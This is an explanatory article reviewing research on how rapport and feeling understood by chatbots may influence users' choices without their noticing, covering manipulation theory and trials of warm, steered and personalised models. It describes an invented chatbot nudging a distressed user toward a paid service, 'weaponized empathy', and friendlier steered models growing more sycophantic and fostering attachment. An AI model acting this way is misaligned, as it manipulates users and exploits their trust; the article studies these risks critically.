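# How rapport with a chatbot can influence people without their noticing

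## What unnoticed influence is, and why rapport might hide it

Chatbots are programs that converse in ordinary language. Current ones run on large language models, which learn from enormous collections of text how to continue whatever a user types. People ask them about grammar and tax, and also about marriages, diagnoses and debts. Many users feel that the program understood them. These conversations can also change what a person believes or chooses, and researchers have begun to ask whether people who feel understood are more easily influenced and less likely to notice it.

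Unnoticed influence is a change in a person's beliefs or choices that can be detected by using a comparison group, but that the person does not report when asked. It differs from covert influence, in which a designer or a system conceals the aim or the method. People sometimes notice covert influence and often miss influence that nobody tried to conceal. There is good evidence that chatbots can influence people without their noticing, but much weaker evidence that rapport is the reason.

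In an invented example, a woman named Mira tells a chatbot that her father has moved into a care home and that she has stopped opening the bills. The chatbot replies that anyone would dread them after a month like that, and that she seems to have done the planning for the whole family alone. Mira hadn't put it that way, but she agrees, and she goes on to mention a sister abroad who never calls and a loan she has told nobody about. A few messages later, the chatbot suggests a budgeting service that costs nine euros a month and says it might take a weight off her mind. She signs up that night. If a friend asked her the next morning why she chose that service, she would say she needed to get on top of the bills, and she would not mention the chatbot.

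The exchange doesn't feel like a sales pitch, and perhaps it wasn't one. The service may suit her well. But the company behind the chatbot may also earn a fee for each new customer, or the model may have learned in training that users like a concrete suggestion at this point. She cannot tell from the conversation. The philosopher Klenk (2025) opens *Ethics of Generative AI* with a similar scene, in which a woman in a café confides in an old friend who listens patiently and never interrupts. The friend once became forgetful and shallow, "but that has since been fixed", which suggests that the friend is software.

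### Feeling understood

Rapport is a sense of mutual attention, warmth and coordination in a conversation. Feeling understood is the narrower belief that the other party grasps, accepts and cares about what one has said. A patient can feel understood by a brisk doctor despite having hardly any rapport with them, and a customer can have rapport with a chatty hairdresser without feeling understood.

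Psychologists call the feeling of being understood perceived responsiveness, and Reis (2007) proposed it as a possible organising theme for the whole science of relationships. In a model of intimacy that Harry Reis and Phillip Shaver published in 1988, a reply feels responsive when the speaker finds it understanding (it accurately captures their needs, feelings and situation), validating (it confirms that they are accepted and valued) and caring (it shows affection and concern). In Mira's case, the line about the envelopes is validating. The line about planning for the whole family shows understanding, and it affects her because she had not said it herself.

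Reis and Shaver argued that intimacy depends more on how the speaker interprets the listener's response than on what the speaker disclosed or how the listener actually responded, so a friend who tries hard can still fail to create it. They were writing about people, but the point applies fairly easily to machines, because a person can feel understood even when nobody understands them.

Laurenceau, Barrett and Pietromonaco (1998), in *Intimacy as an Interpersonal Process*, tested the model with diaries. In their first study, 69 students filled in a form after every social interaction of ten minutes or more for a week, covering 1,494 encounters between two people. They rated how much they and their partner had disclosed, how accepted they felt and how intimate the encounter was. Disclosure by each person was associated with greater intimacy, and feeling accepted accounted for part of that association.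 A second study, two weeks long and with broader measures, found that disclosing emotions predicted intimacy better than disclosing facts. These findings are correlations among ratings that one person gave at one sitting, and the studies measured closeness, not whether people took the other person's advice.

### From a confided worry to a habit

The hypothesis about chatbots adds several steps to this model. A user discloses something personal, and the reply feels responsive, so the user becomes less guarded and discloses more. The chatbot can then draw on more personal information when it gives advice. The user likes the advice and the company, returns, and begins to rely on the chatbot, meaning they act on its suggestions. Each step needs its own evidence, and the evidence so far is uneven.

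The idea that rapport lowers people's guard rests mostly on theory. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) draw on the idea that people carry over social habits from human conversation to any machine that is polite, empathetic and quick to take its turn. People may therefore be less defensive when scrutinising what a program says if it seems human. The paper also cites a pooled analysis of earlier studies that counts somewhat against this hypothesis. Human-like cues in text chatbots had small effects overall, and they affected perceptions, rapport and trust more than overt behaviour, so a person can warm to a chatbot without acting differently.

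A month of chat can give an AI system enough information to predict a person's values moderately well. In *AI and My Values*, Yun, Su and Wang (2026) had 20 people text a chatbot companion for a month, with an average of 159 exchanges on 110 topics. An AI system then used the chats to predict how each person would answer a standard 57-item questionnaire about values. Its predictions agreed moderately with people's own answers, but overstated how much they valued self-direction and understated how much they valued tradition. Even so, after a two-hour interview in which participants examined what the system had inferred about them, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values. Yun and colleagues warn that such a system could practice "weaponized empathy", using the guise of understanding to deceive or misdirect people. Their experiment studied how people judge the system's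 picture of them and did not test this risk.

Carrillo and colleagues cite research in which earlier trust and reliance shaped later trust and reliance on AI advice. A good first conversation could therefore make someone more likely to trust and rely on the chatbot's advice when they return, even on a tenth visit. The whole sequence could also be innocent, because someone who discloses more gets advice that fits better, and it is sensible to rely on such advice. A chatbot might also change minds through facts and arguments alone, with its warmth making the conversation pleasant but no more persuasive.

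### Why the pressure may not feel like pressure

In 1966, the American psychologist Jack Brehm described reactance, the urge to resist that arises when people feel their freedom to choose is under threat. When people are told they must take the blue one, the red one becomes more appealing. An order or a third reminder will often trigger reactance, but a suggestion at the end of a sympathetic message probably won't, because Mira experiences the choice as her own and sees nothing to resist.

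Marian Friestad and Peter Wright's 1994 persuasion knowledge model describes another defence, which is what people know about persuasion attempts and use to recognise and resist them. Through years of seeing advertisements and dealing with shop assistants, people learn what tactics look like and what the other side wants. Once they recognise a tactic, they interpret it differently, so "That colour suits you" sounds like a compliment from a sister but a sales technique from an assistant on commission. This defence depends on recognising the tactic first, and Mira came to talk about her father, in a setting that looks nothing like a shop. People have also had far longer to learn the habits of salesmen than those of chatbots.

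Neither theory implies that warmth always helps the persuader. If Mira found out about a fee, she might see the kind line about the envelopes as bait, and the chatbot would lose influence. A user's calm is also weak evidence of unnoticed influence, since good advice doesn't provoke reactance either.

### What a study has to measure

People discussing chatbot influence mix up three measurements: whether choices differed from those of a comparison group, whether people noticed the influence, and how they rated the adviser.

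Suppose 100 users each have to choose between two budgeting services, A and B (a shopping experiment with books had a roughly similar set-up). A computer randomly assigns 50 of them to a warm chatbot that steers them towards B and 50 to a neutral one that describes both services. Because chance alone decides who is in which group, a difference in choices too large to be luck must come from the chatbots. In the neutral group, 15 people (30%) pick B, compared with 30 (60%) in the steered group, a gap of 30 percentage points. If the steering drove nobody towards A, about 15 of the steered users chose B because of it, though we can't tell which 15.

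Now the researcher asks the 50 steered users whether the chatbot swayed their choice, and ten say yes. Most of the 40 who say no did not change course, because the chatbot moved only 15 of the 50. Of those 15, at most ten said yes, so between five and 15 did not report the influence. The wording of the question also matters, because a user may notice that the chatbot favoured B and still deny that this made any difference.

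The table sets this result beside two others that the same 100 users could have produced.

| Invented outcome | Picked B: steered / neutral group | Steered users who said it swayed them | Average rating out of 5: steered / neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering that few notice | 30 / 15 | 10 of 50 | 4.4 / 4.4 |
| Good company, no effect | 15 / 15 | 12 of 50 | 4.8 / 3.9 |
| Pressure that people see | 30 / 15 | 20 of 50 | 2.7 / 4.4 |

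In the middle row, people loved the warm chatbot and a dozen believed it had swayed them, yet B did no better than in the neutral group. In the bottom row, the steering worked as well as in the top row, but more people knew it had worked, and they resented it. So people's ratings of a chatbot are not evidence of whether it influenced them.

None of these outcomes would show that rapport influenced users' choices. To test that, the experiment needs another 50 users and a chatbot that steers towards B just as strongly but in a flat, impersonal tone. If 30 of those users also pick B, the steering influenced their choices and the warmth had no additional effect that this experiment could detect.

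Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults hold four weekly conversations with one of four language models, on climate change, health misinformation or maths anxiety. After each conversation, participants rated how much it had changed their views. Those who trusted language models more, and those who were more agreeable or extraverted, tended to report more change, and the paper's title says that the models can persuade *only* susceptible people. Self-reports can't support the word "only", because someone whose view shifted without their noticing would report no change and count as unpersuaded. The researchers also tracked how strongly participants held to their original arguments and found this fairly stable, but every participant talked to a model, so there was no control group for comparison.

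Researchers who preregister a study file their hypotheses and analysis plan before they collect the data, which makes it harder to search the results later for a measurement that came out well.

### Must manipulation be hidden?

Philosophers disagree about whether this kind of influence counts as manipulation. The answer matters in practice because the European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems.

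Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence on another person's decision-making. Persuasion, as they use the term, appeals openly to a person's capacity to deliberate, with arguments or incentives the person can turn down. Coercion removes every acceptable option but one. A coerced person still knows what is happening, while a manipulated person doesn't and feels like a puppet on finding out. Manipulation can harm someone without leading to a bad outcome. For example, if friends secretly arrange for a martini lover to see articles about calories so that she will stay sober, they are manipulating her even though she agrees she shouldn't drink.

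On this account, an influence can be open even if nobody understands its psychology. People can guess roughly why cigarette packets carry graphic warnings. But if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to put them there to drive smokers to drink, that reasonable assumption would be wrong and the influence would count as hidden. Similarly, Mira assumes the budgeting service came up because of her bills. If it came up because of a fee the company doesn't disclose, she was wrong about what kind of conversation she was having. Roessler and Susser (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, add that online manipulators target and exploit weak points in how a person makes decisions. A worry that someone confides is a fair guide to those weak points.

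Klenk objects in *(Online) Manipulation* that people can manipulate each other openly. A father who dislikes his daughter's plan to visit New York tells her again and again that her parents will be sick with fear, until she cancels out of guilt. She may know exactly what he is doing. Klenk's own example is Zaire, an expert in online advertising who starts seeing advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows how the targeting works and why she is seeing them, but she still begins to doubt her decision not to have children.

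Susser and colleagues had already answered the point about guilt trips. They argue that someone who knows another person is working on their guilt either cannot resist, which makes it coercion, or can resist but doesn't, which means they were moved by bad reasons. This argument doesn't seem to cover Zaire's case. Nobody coerced her, and it is hard to say what reason, good or bad, she got from a picture of a pram.

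Klenk also objects that if manipulation has to stay hidden, whether it took place depends on how alert the victim was. A buyer who sees through a car salesman's flattery would not have been manipulated. Governments might then conclude that they should train buyers to be watchful, when they could regulate the salesman. Susser and colleagues can weaken this objection because they also recognize manipulative practices, which are strategies that one should expect to result in manipulation whether or not a particular target falls for them.

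Klenk proposes instead that a manipulator wants a person to do, think or feel something and picks a method without caring whether it reveals any reasons the person may have to do so. He first called this carelessness, but in *Rethinking Manipulation* he changed the term to indifference, because "carelessness" made people think of lazy manipulators and the typical manipulator plans carefully. The definition covers the father and the advertisers, as well as parents who use whatever works to get a toddler into a coat. Klenk accepts this last case because he does not think manipulation is always wrong.

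The two accounts differ on whether a chatbot can manipulate someone without anybody intending it. Susser and colleagues require that somebody intends to hide the influence. Suppose nobody at the company behind Mira's chatbot planned anything, and the model learned from millions of user ratings that people like replies that offer sympathy and then a product. On their account, nobody manipulated her, however little she noticed. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, argues that indifference requires no intention. A reply qualifies if it has the function of producing an effect on the user but not of revealing reasons. As a rough check, he suggests comparing the output with what the system would have produced if it had aimed to reveal reasons to that particular user, and treating a gap as a warning sign. He admits that philosophers still have to explain what revealing reasons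 involves. He also sees a risk that every generative AI system will count as manipulative, which would make the criterion useless for sorting good uses from bad ones.

Neither account equates unnoticed influence with manipulation. An experiment that asks people what they noticed bears fairly directly on the hidden-influence account, though researchers would also have to establish what the designers intended. It bears much less on Klenk's account, which requires knowing what the developers trained the system to achieve.

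Honest persuasion is acceptable on either view. It gives the person reasons they can inspect and leaves the decision to them, and it can be sympathetic and still do both. The chatbot's reply could have stated that the service costs nine euros, that the company takes a share, and that a free spreadsheet would do most of the same things. The review *Responsiveness in romantic partners' interactions* describes good listening as taking in what the other person is conveying and how they see it, then having the ability and motivation to convey understanding, validation and caring. None of that requires the listener to want a particular result. A friend who had heard Mira out might never have mentioned budgeting, or might have offered to come round on Tuesday and open the envelopes with her.

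## Experiments on feeling heard by a machine

To test whether a machine can make someone feel understood, researchers have shown people replies from humans and from language models and asked how the replies made them feel. People's responses depend partly on the words and partly on who they think wrote them. To separate these effects, researchers in several experiments deceived participants about who wrote the replies.

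### The same words under two labels

In *AI can help people feel heard* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak asked people to describe a complex situation they were dealing with. Each person then received a reply written by either another person or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers also varied what they told people about who wrote the reply, and some of it was false. Participants rated how heard and understood they felt, how accurate the reply was, and how connected they felt to whoever had written it.

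If every label were accurate, a low score for the machine could mean that it wrote a poor reply or that people don't like hearing from machines. Adding false labels gives researchers all four combinations of author and label, so they can change one while keeping the other the same.

The AI replies scored higher than the human ones on every measure, but people gave lower scores when they believed an AI had written to them. When the labels were true, these effects roughly cancelled out. Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) report in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that people then felt equally heard by the AI and the humans. They also point out that the human replies came from laypeople with no training in emotional support, so the experiment did not compare the AI with good counsellors.

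Other experiments have also found an effect of the label. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026) describes one in which an AI wrote every reply. Participants still found the replies more empathetic when the label named a human author. The more they suspected that this supposed human had used AI to edit the text, the less empathetic they found it. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, people rated advice labelled as human as more empathic than advice labelled as AI. The gap was about a quarter of a standard deviation, so the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. Advice labelled as the joint work of a human and an AI was rated no higher than advice labelled as AI alone.

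An AI label therefore makes people feel somewhat less understood, but it doesn't show them what the machine's owner wants from them. Labels such as "Sponsored" are meant to show that.

### What a good reply contains

Yin and colleagues also asked outside raters to assess the replies. The raters found that the AI was more disciplined than the humans in offering emotional support and avoided giving too many practical suggestions, which may do less to make people feel heard. A person who hears about a stack of unopened bills may recommend direct debits straight away. Mira's chatbot waited several messages before making its suggestion, and if the raters' finding applies to her, that delay was part of why she felt understood.

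Across four experiments, Ovsyannikova and colleagues had 556 people read short first-person accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply from ChatGPT and one from a human. Some of the human replies came from people the researchers had selected for their compassionate writing, and others from trained volunteers on Toronto crisis lines. Readers rated ChatGPT's replies as more compassionate, even when they knew which were which.

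In the fourth experiment, 58 readers also rated how responsive each reply was, using the three parts of Reis and Shaver's model. Understanding, for example, included restating what the writer had said or asking more about it. Readers rated the AI as more responsive, and this partly accounted for its higher compassion ratings. But they were judging replies to somebody else, so they could tell whether a reply looked understanding, which is not quite the same as feeling understood by it. Readers who simply liked a reply may also have rated it highly for both responsiveness and compassion.

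In an experiment at the University of Southern California, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's behaviour and measured the effect on the people talking to it. The study, *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, had 115 participants, most of them around 20, who each held 18 short exchanges with a chatbot they knew was an AI. The topic was biology, American history, healthy living or relationship advice. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. For the rest, they varied its cognitive empathy (working out what another person thinks or feels) and affective empathy (appearing to share the feeling). Participants rated the chatbot on seven-point scales after every two exchanges.

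| Feature raised from minimal to maximal | Change in closeness | Change in trust |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth | +0.76 | +0.60 |
| Competence | +0.41 | +2.31 |
| Cognitive empathy | +0.24 | +0.50 |
| Affective empathy | +0.27 | none detected |

Warmth raised closeness the most, but competence raised trust far more than warmth did. A chatbot that seems to share someone's sadness may therefore feel closer without seeming any more reliable. Raising warmth from minimal to medium added 0.60 points to closeness, while raising it from medium to maximal added only about 0.16. The participants did not become very attached. In the group where the researchers varied warmth and competence, closeness averaged 2.5 out of 7 on the personal topics and 1.7 on biology and history.

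The figures for cognitive empathy are harder to interpret. When Kadambi and colleagues instructed the chatbot to show as much of it as possible, participants rated its cognitive empathy only 0.31 points higher, but its competence 0.80 points higher. They may have trusted it more because it seemed capable, not because it seemed to understand them.

### Closeness without a listener

Psychologists use the Fast Friends Procedure to bring strangers together quickly by having them take turns answering questions that invite them to open up. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) adapted it for *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, in which 492 students in Germany spent about 15 minutes exchanging written answers with an unseen partner. Some groups were assigned small talk and others deep talk, with questions about their most treasured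 memory or what they valued most in a friendship.

The researchers had collected all the partner's answers in advance, some from real students in a laboratory and the rest from PaLM 2, a Google model they had asked in February 2024 to invent six students and answer for them. Random pauses of three to ten seconds made the exchange seem live. At the end, participants rated how close they felt by choosing one of nine pictures of two circles, which ranged from barely touching to almost merged.

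In the first experiment, everyone believed their partner was human. After deep talk, those who had read the AI's answers averaged 4.48 on the circles, compared with 3.85 for those who had read real students' answers. After small talk, the averages were 3.82 for the AI's answers and 4.33 for the students', though that difference could be due to chance.

The AI's deep-talk answers contained more words about the self, emotions and other people, which the researchers counted as self-disclosure, and participants tended to feel closer to partners who disclosed more. This correlation was weak and was based on only twelve sets of answers. Kleinert and colleagues suggest that people hold back on emotional subjects because a listener might react badly or misuse what they hear, whereas a model doesn't face that risk. For example, a real student may hesitate to tell a stranger about her parents' divorce,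 while a model answering as an invented student can discuss one frankly.

Because the answers already existed, none could be tailored to what the participant had written. Someone who described a grandmother's funeral would have received the same next message as someone who described a beach holiday. Participants still felt close to their partner. The experiment is good evidence that a machine's apparent openness can create closeness, but weaker evidence about feeling understood, which the researchers did not measure separately.

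Laurenceau and colleagues found in their diary studies that people felt closer when they disclosed more, but Kleinert and colleagues found no reliable link between the two. This may also be because participants in the Kleinert study received no responsive replies.

A second experiment added groups who believed they were talking to an AI. Averaged over both kinds of partner, closeness was 3.72 when the partner was labeled an AI and 4.17 when the partner was labeled human. People also wrote less when they thought they were talking to an AI, about 182 words compared with 198, although the share of self-disclosing words hardly changed. Still, people who knowingly talked to an AI felt about one point closer at the end than they had after the opening introductions.

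The paper's full title adds that the AI outperformed humans "only when labelled as human", and the evidence for this is suggestive. Under the AI label, the averages for the two kinds of partner work out at about 3.7 each, so the AI's lead had gone, but the label's effect on the size of that lead was not statistically significant. In the Yin experiment, the AI also lost its advantage when people were told it was an AI, though Kleinert and colleagues describe a reversal and Ovsyannikova and colleagues report a tie.

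Some users open up more easily because they know they are talking to a machine. In *Seeking Emotional and Mental Health Support From Generative AI*, a study of people who had used ChatGPT for support, a 20-year-old man described the replies he got after his father's death. He said they read as if a person cared, and he told it more because "I didn't feel I was being a burden". He also felt that no real human was behind the messages.

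### Choosing a person and preferring the machine's reply

Outside a laboratory, people usually know whether they are writing to a friend or a chatbot, and choose between them. Wenger and colleagues built their four experiments around that choice. In the first, 152 people imagined themselves in 20 painful situations, such as going to their parents' house to tell their father how much they cared and learning that he had died in his sleep. Each time, they picked a card from a deck marked "HUMAN" or one marked "AI" and received a reply that really came from that source.

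Participants picked the human deck 57% of the time, and 58% to 62% of the time in the other three experiments. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher. In the second experiment, for example, the AI's replies scored 0.84 points higher on a measure of feeling heard. The researchers call this pattern the AI empathy choice paradox.

The size of the AI's lead depended heavily on who wrote the human replies. In the first two experiments, undergraduate research assistants wrote them. For the third, Wenger and colleagues used the better replies that Ovsyannikova and colleagues had collected, including those from the crisis-line volunteers, and the AI's lead on feeling heard shrank to 0.21 points. The AI had no dependable advantage over these writers in how authentic the replies felt or how connected people felt to the author.

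In the fourth experiment, 148 people each described six situations from their own lives for which they would appreciate an empathetic response, and chose a human or an AI to respond to each. The researchers then obtained replies to up to two of these situations, one from each source the person had chosen. When participants came back to read them, the AI's replies scored 0.26 points higher. Because participants chose which situations went to the AI, part of that gap may reflect differences between the situations. For example, someone might choose the AI for a dispute with a landlord and a human for a miscarriage, which would give the human a much harder task.

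Participants also thought that the AI had put more effort into its replies, and the more effort they saw, the more heard they felt. Wenger and colleagues aren't sure what participants meant by effort, since a model doesn't get tired. Some may have answered as though the AI were a person. A long, careful message from a friend is a sign that the friend spent time on it, and people may respond similarly to such a message from a machine.

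The general preference for humans therefore offers limited protection against a persuasive chatbot. In the first and fourth experiments, about a quarter of participants chose the AI most of the time. Someone like Mira, who has started typing to a chatbot, has already chosen the AI, and the ratings suggest that she may well like its reply.

### From feeling to action

These experiments measured how people felt about a reply or its author. Kadambi and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the chatbot, but did not test whether anyone followed its relationship advice. Most of the encounters were also short, and feeling understood for 15 minutes may differ from feeling understood over four weeks.

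Kleinert and colleagues came closest to measuring what people would do. After the conversation, participants played a game with real money in which they decided how much to transfer to their partner. Almost half (47.4%) transferred the maximum, which left little variation for testing whether people who felt closer also trusted more, and the researchers dropped the game from the analysis.

They nevertheless warn that people are far more likely to buy something or send money when the request seems to come from a friend. That is plausible, but they didn't test it.

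## Four weeks with a chatbot that acts like a friend

Someone who turns to a chatbot for advice may talk to it every day for months, long enough for the feeling of being understood to fade or for a habit to form. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports two trials with 3,534 British adults. Researchers at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, ran the trials. In one trial, 2,028 people signed up to talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. In the other, 1,506 people had a single session and answered more questions about a month later.

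The trials compared relationship-seeking models with relationship-avoiding ones. A relationship-seeking model behaves like a friend. It jokes, claims to have feelings and experiences, gradually reveals more about itself and acts as if it is personally invested in the user. A relationship-avoiding model is formal and impersonal.

### Turning one trait up or down

Kirk and colleagues made a chatbot friendlier by using a steering vector, which changes the model's internal calculations directly. They could have just told it to be friendly, but nobody knows whether "very warm" produces twice as much warmth as "warm", and users can talk a model out of its instructions.

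A language model processes text in a stack of layers, each of which represents the text as long lists of numbers called activations. A steering vector is a list of the same length. To find one for friendliness, the researchers had language models write thousands of example conversations, each with a friend-like reply and a distant one. A training procedure then adjusted the vector until adding it to the activations at one layer made the friend-like replies more likely, and subtracting it made the distant replies more likely.

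During a conversation, the program multiplies the vector by a chosen dose:

steered activations = original activations + (dose × steering vector)

Suppose one activation is 0.8 and the matching number in the vector is 0.2. At a dose of +0.5 the model continues with 0.9, and at a dose of −1 it continues with 0.6. At a dose of 0 it behaves as usual.

The trials used five doses, from −1 to +1 in steps of 0.5. This allows researchers to draw a dose-response curve, as in a drug trial, and see whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses. A trial with one warm and one cold chatbot can show only that people respond to them differently.

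In a preliminary study, 297 people judged that friendliness rose evenly with the dose, while the text stayed coherent. The researchers also simulated users who asked the model to change its manner halfway through a conversation. On a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, the steered models' scores changed by less than 0.25 points, while the scores of models given only written instructions fell by about four.

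The vector also made the model more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy. Its average score on sycophancy tests rose from 36.9% at a dose of −1.5 to 88.6% at +1.5. The main trials used a slightly narrower range of doses, but their friendlier chatbots were probably also more sycophantic, so any effect on users could come from either trait.

### Closer, but no more helpful

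In the four-week trial, Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned each person a dose, a type of topic, and a chatbot with or without memory of earlier conversations. About half the participants discussed emotional topics, such as their health, careers or relationships, and the rest debated British policy. All participants rated the chatbot after every conversation and their attachment to it once a week, on scales from 0 to 100. Perceived understanding combined three statements: that they felt connected to the AI, that it was aware of what they were thinking or feeling, and that it really understood them.

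The first column of figures in the table compares the two positive doses with the two negative ones. The second compares emotional topics with political ones.

| Rating | Relationship-seeking minus relationship-avoiding | Emotional minus political |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Likeability | +5.44 | +2.08 |
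| Helpfulness | none detected (+0.22) | −4.34 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

People with relationship-seeking models also scored 6.04 points higher on separation distress, a measure of how sad they felt that the week's conversations were over. The friendlier models made people feel better understood and more attached, but didn't make them feel better helped. Reliance rose much less than perceived understanding, and the increase was barely statistically significant. Warmth also increased closeness more than trust in the experiment by Kadambi and colleagues.

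All these differences are between a friendly chatbot and a deliberately cold one. Most commercial chatbots are not cold, so switching from an ordinary one to a friendlier one would probably make less difference.

The topic affected reliance more than the chatbot's manner did. Reliance was higher for emotional conversations than for political ones. Some difference is to be expected, because a debate about rail fares gives people little advice to act on. But the gap also widened, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth, and the gap in comfort with sharing personal thoughts grew from 4.15 to 9.26. Meanwhile, helpfulness ratings for the emotional conversations fell relative to the political ones. Someone in Mira's position might therefore come to rely on the chatbot more while finding each conversation less useful.

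### Why more friendliness can backfire

Most of the curves peaked at +0.5 rather than at +1, the friendliest setting. People found the +0.5 version the most engaging, grew most attached to it and were most inclined to see it as a friend. At +1 they liked the chatbot less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort that people are thought to feel when a robot looks almost human. A chatbot that claims to have lived through a divorce may put people off in a similar way.

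Watching for excessive charm may therefore not protect users well. A company that wanted people to become attached to its chatbot would do better to make it moderately friendly, which is also harder to recognise as a tactic.

To see where commercial products stood, the researchers gave 100 prompts to each of 100 models released between 2023 and 2025, and had another model score the replies. The scores rose by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model matched a dose of about 0.28, so it was friendlier than the unsteered model in the trials and not far below the peak. The exact position of that peak is uncertain because the researchers tested only five doses.

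### Feeling less understood and more attached

In their first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the difference was four points, because participants had grown a little bored with the friendly models and had warmed to the formal ones. Companies often train models on people's reactions to single conversations, which is when a friendly manner appeals most.

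Perceived understanding also fell, by an average of 1.70 points a week, and somewhat faster with the friendlier models. Separation distress rose by 1.92 points a week, and it too changed faster with the friendlier models. Much of that rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the chatbot. The statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week" meant something different then than it had in earlier weeks, when more conversations were still to come.

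These opposite trends are hard to explain if people depend on a chatbot simply because it makes them feel understood, since their attachment should then weaken as the feeling fades. Kirk and colleagues instead use a distinction from addiction research between liking something (the pleasure it gives) and wanting it (the drive to seek it out). Feeling understood might help start a habit that then continues without that feeling. The trial did not test this sequence directly, and people who used the friendlier models still felt better understood, on average over the month, than those who used the formal ones.

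The researchers also sorted individuals by whether their liking and wanting went up or down. For 23.0% of them, sadness at the end of each week rose while enjoyment fell. A relationship-seeking model produced about one more such person for every 23 users than a relationship-avoiding model did. Among people who discussed emotional topics with a relationship-seeking model, there was one more for every 11 users than among those who debated politics with a formal model. The sorting is not a diagnosis of dependence, because it used only the direction of each trend and counted a person whose sadness increased very slightly the same as one who was miserable.

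At the end of the month, participants learned that the researchers would shut down the servers. They could say goodbye to the chatbot or finish immediately. Their pay was fixed, so saying goodbye took extra time without earning them more. About 44% did so. This is better evidence than a rating because people had to do something, but it may partly measure politeness. The overall difference between relationship-seeking and relationship-avoiding models was not statistically significant, partly because many people also said goodbye to the coldest version. Of the people who said goodbye to that version, 15.8% felt more negative towards it afterwards, compared with 2.0% to 3.5% at the other doses.

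The odds of saying goodbye were about twice as high after a month of conversations as after a single session. The researchers did not randomly assign people to the two trials, so other differences between the groups could have contributed. The four-week trial itself provides stronger evidence that people wanted more AI companionship. After a month with a relationship-seeking model, participants rated themselves 5.83 points more likely to seek AI companionship in future than those who used a relationship-avoiding one. The researchers found no such effect in the single-session trial a month later.

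### Does influence deepen with use?

These results do not show whether people who are more attached to a chatbot are easier to influence. The reliance score combined people's responses to two statements. One was that they wished they could discuss problems or decisions with the AI between sessions, and the other was that they had used its information or acted on its advice that week. Someone who missed the chatbot but ignored all its suggestions could still get a fairly high score. The score is also little help in measuring unnoticed influence, because people who report acting on advice have noticed that they did so.

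In the emotional conversations, the researchers were not trying to lead anyone to a particular opinion. In the political ones, the chatbot argued for a policy, and participants also had weekly discussions about moral dilemmas and about giving part of a bonus to charity. Kirk and colleagues left the persuasion results for a separate paper, so we cannot tell from the attachment results whether the people who felt closest to the chatbot were the ones who changed their minds.

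Other studies give mixed support to the idea that repeated use deepens the relationship. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationship advice with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. The model had summaries of earlier conversations for one group, details from a questionnaire for another, and no personal information for a third. Repeated use changed how close people felt to the AI, and how competent and useful they found it, more than personalization did. But the kind of personalization affected how people shared information and how receptive they were to advice.

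Memory had similarly limited effects in the four-week trial, although participants noticed it. When asked whether the AI seemed to remember previous conversations, those whose chatbot had a memory gave an average rating of 83.6, compared with 33.0 for the others. But memory made no detectable difference to how engaging, likeable or helpful they found the chatbot, and it moved them only about three points towards seeing it as a friend. Even among chatbots without a memory, participants rated relationship-seeking models 13.2 points more personalized than relationship-avoiding ones. This suggests that a warm manner can make people feel known by a chatbot that remembers nothing about them.

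Users also bring expectations from elsewhere. In *How AI Companionship Develops*, Hwang, Li and colleagues (2025) had 110 people who already used AI companions talk to a generic chatbot once a week for four weeks. At first they saw it differently from their own companions, but from the third week their views of the two began to converge. Everyone talked to the same kind of chatbot, so the study cannot separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of familiarity with the questions. Still, it suggests that some users rebuild a relationship they already know, even when the new program does little to encourage it.

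Carrillo and colleagues found fairly stable opinions, which also counts against assuming that every further conversation shifts a person's views a little more. However, their models had no instructions to act like friends.

### Taking a chatbot's advice

Another study at the UK AI Security Institute provides the most direct figures on what people do after a personal conversation with a chatbot. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,302 British adults to talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed a problem with their health, career or relationships, while a control group talked about hobbies or interests. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked participants whether they had followed the chatbot's advice.

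Among those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said yes, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. The participants knew that the advice came from a language model, and the researchers had told them to treat it with caution, but most still acted on it. Because every group received that warning, the study can't show whether it made people more careful.

The 16-point gap does not measure how much the advice changed behaviour. A tired man who had already decided to go to bed earlier can truthfully say he followed the chatbot's advice to do so, even though it made no difference. Comparing him with the hobby group cannot correct for this because its members received different advice. Researchers would need to know how many similar people start going to bed earlier without hearing the suggestion. Some participants may also have misremembered or given the answer they thought the researchers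 wanted.

Luettgau and colleagues also varied how much personal information the model had. For half of the people discussing personal problems, it was given their demographic details, questionnaire answers and information about the problem. In that half, 77.7% reported following its advice, compared with 73.6% of the others. Because people were assigned at random, the personal information probably caused the difference, though the estimate was only just distinguishable from zero. The researchers think the information helped the model give advice that suited the person's circumstances, which would be a good reason to follow it, regardless of rapport. They also point out that a commercial chatbot may have far more information, gathered over hundreds of conversations.

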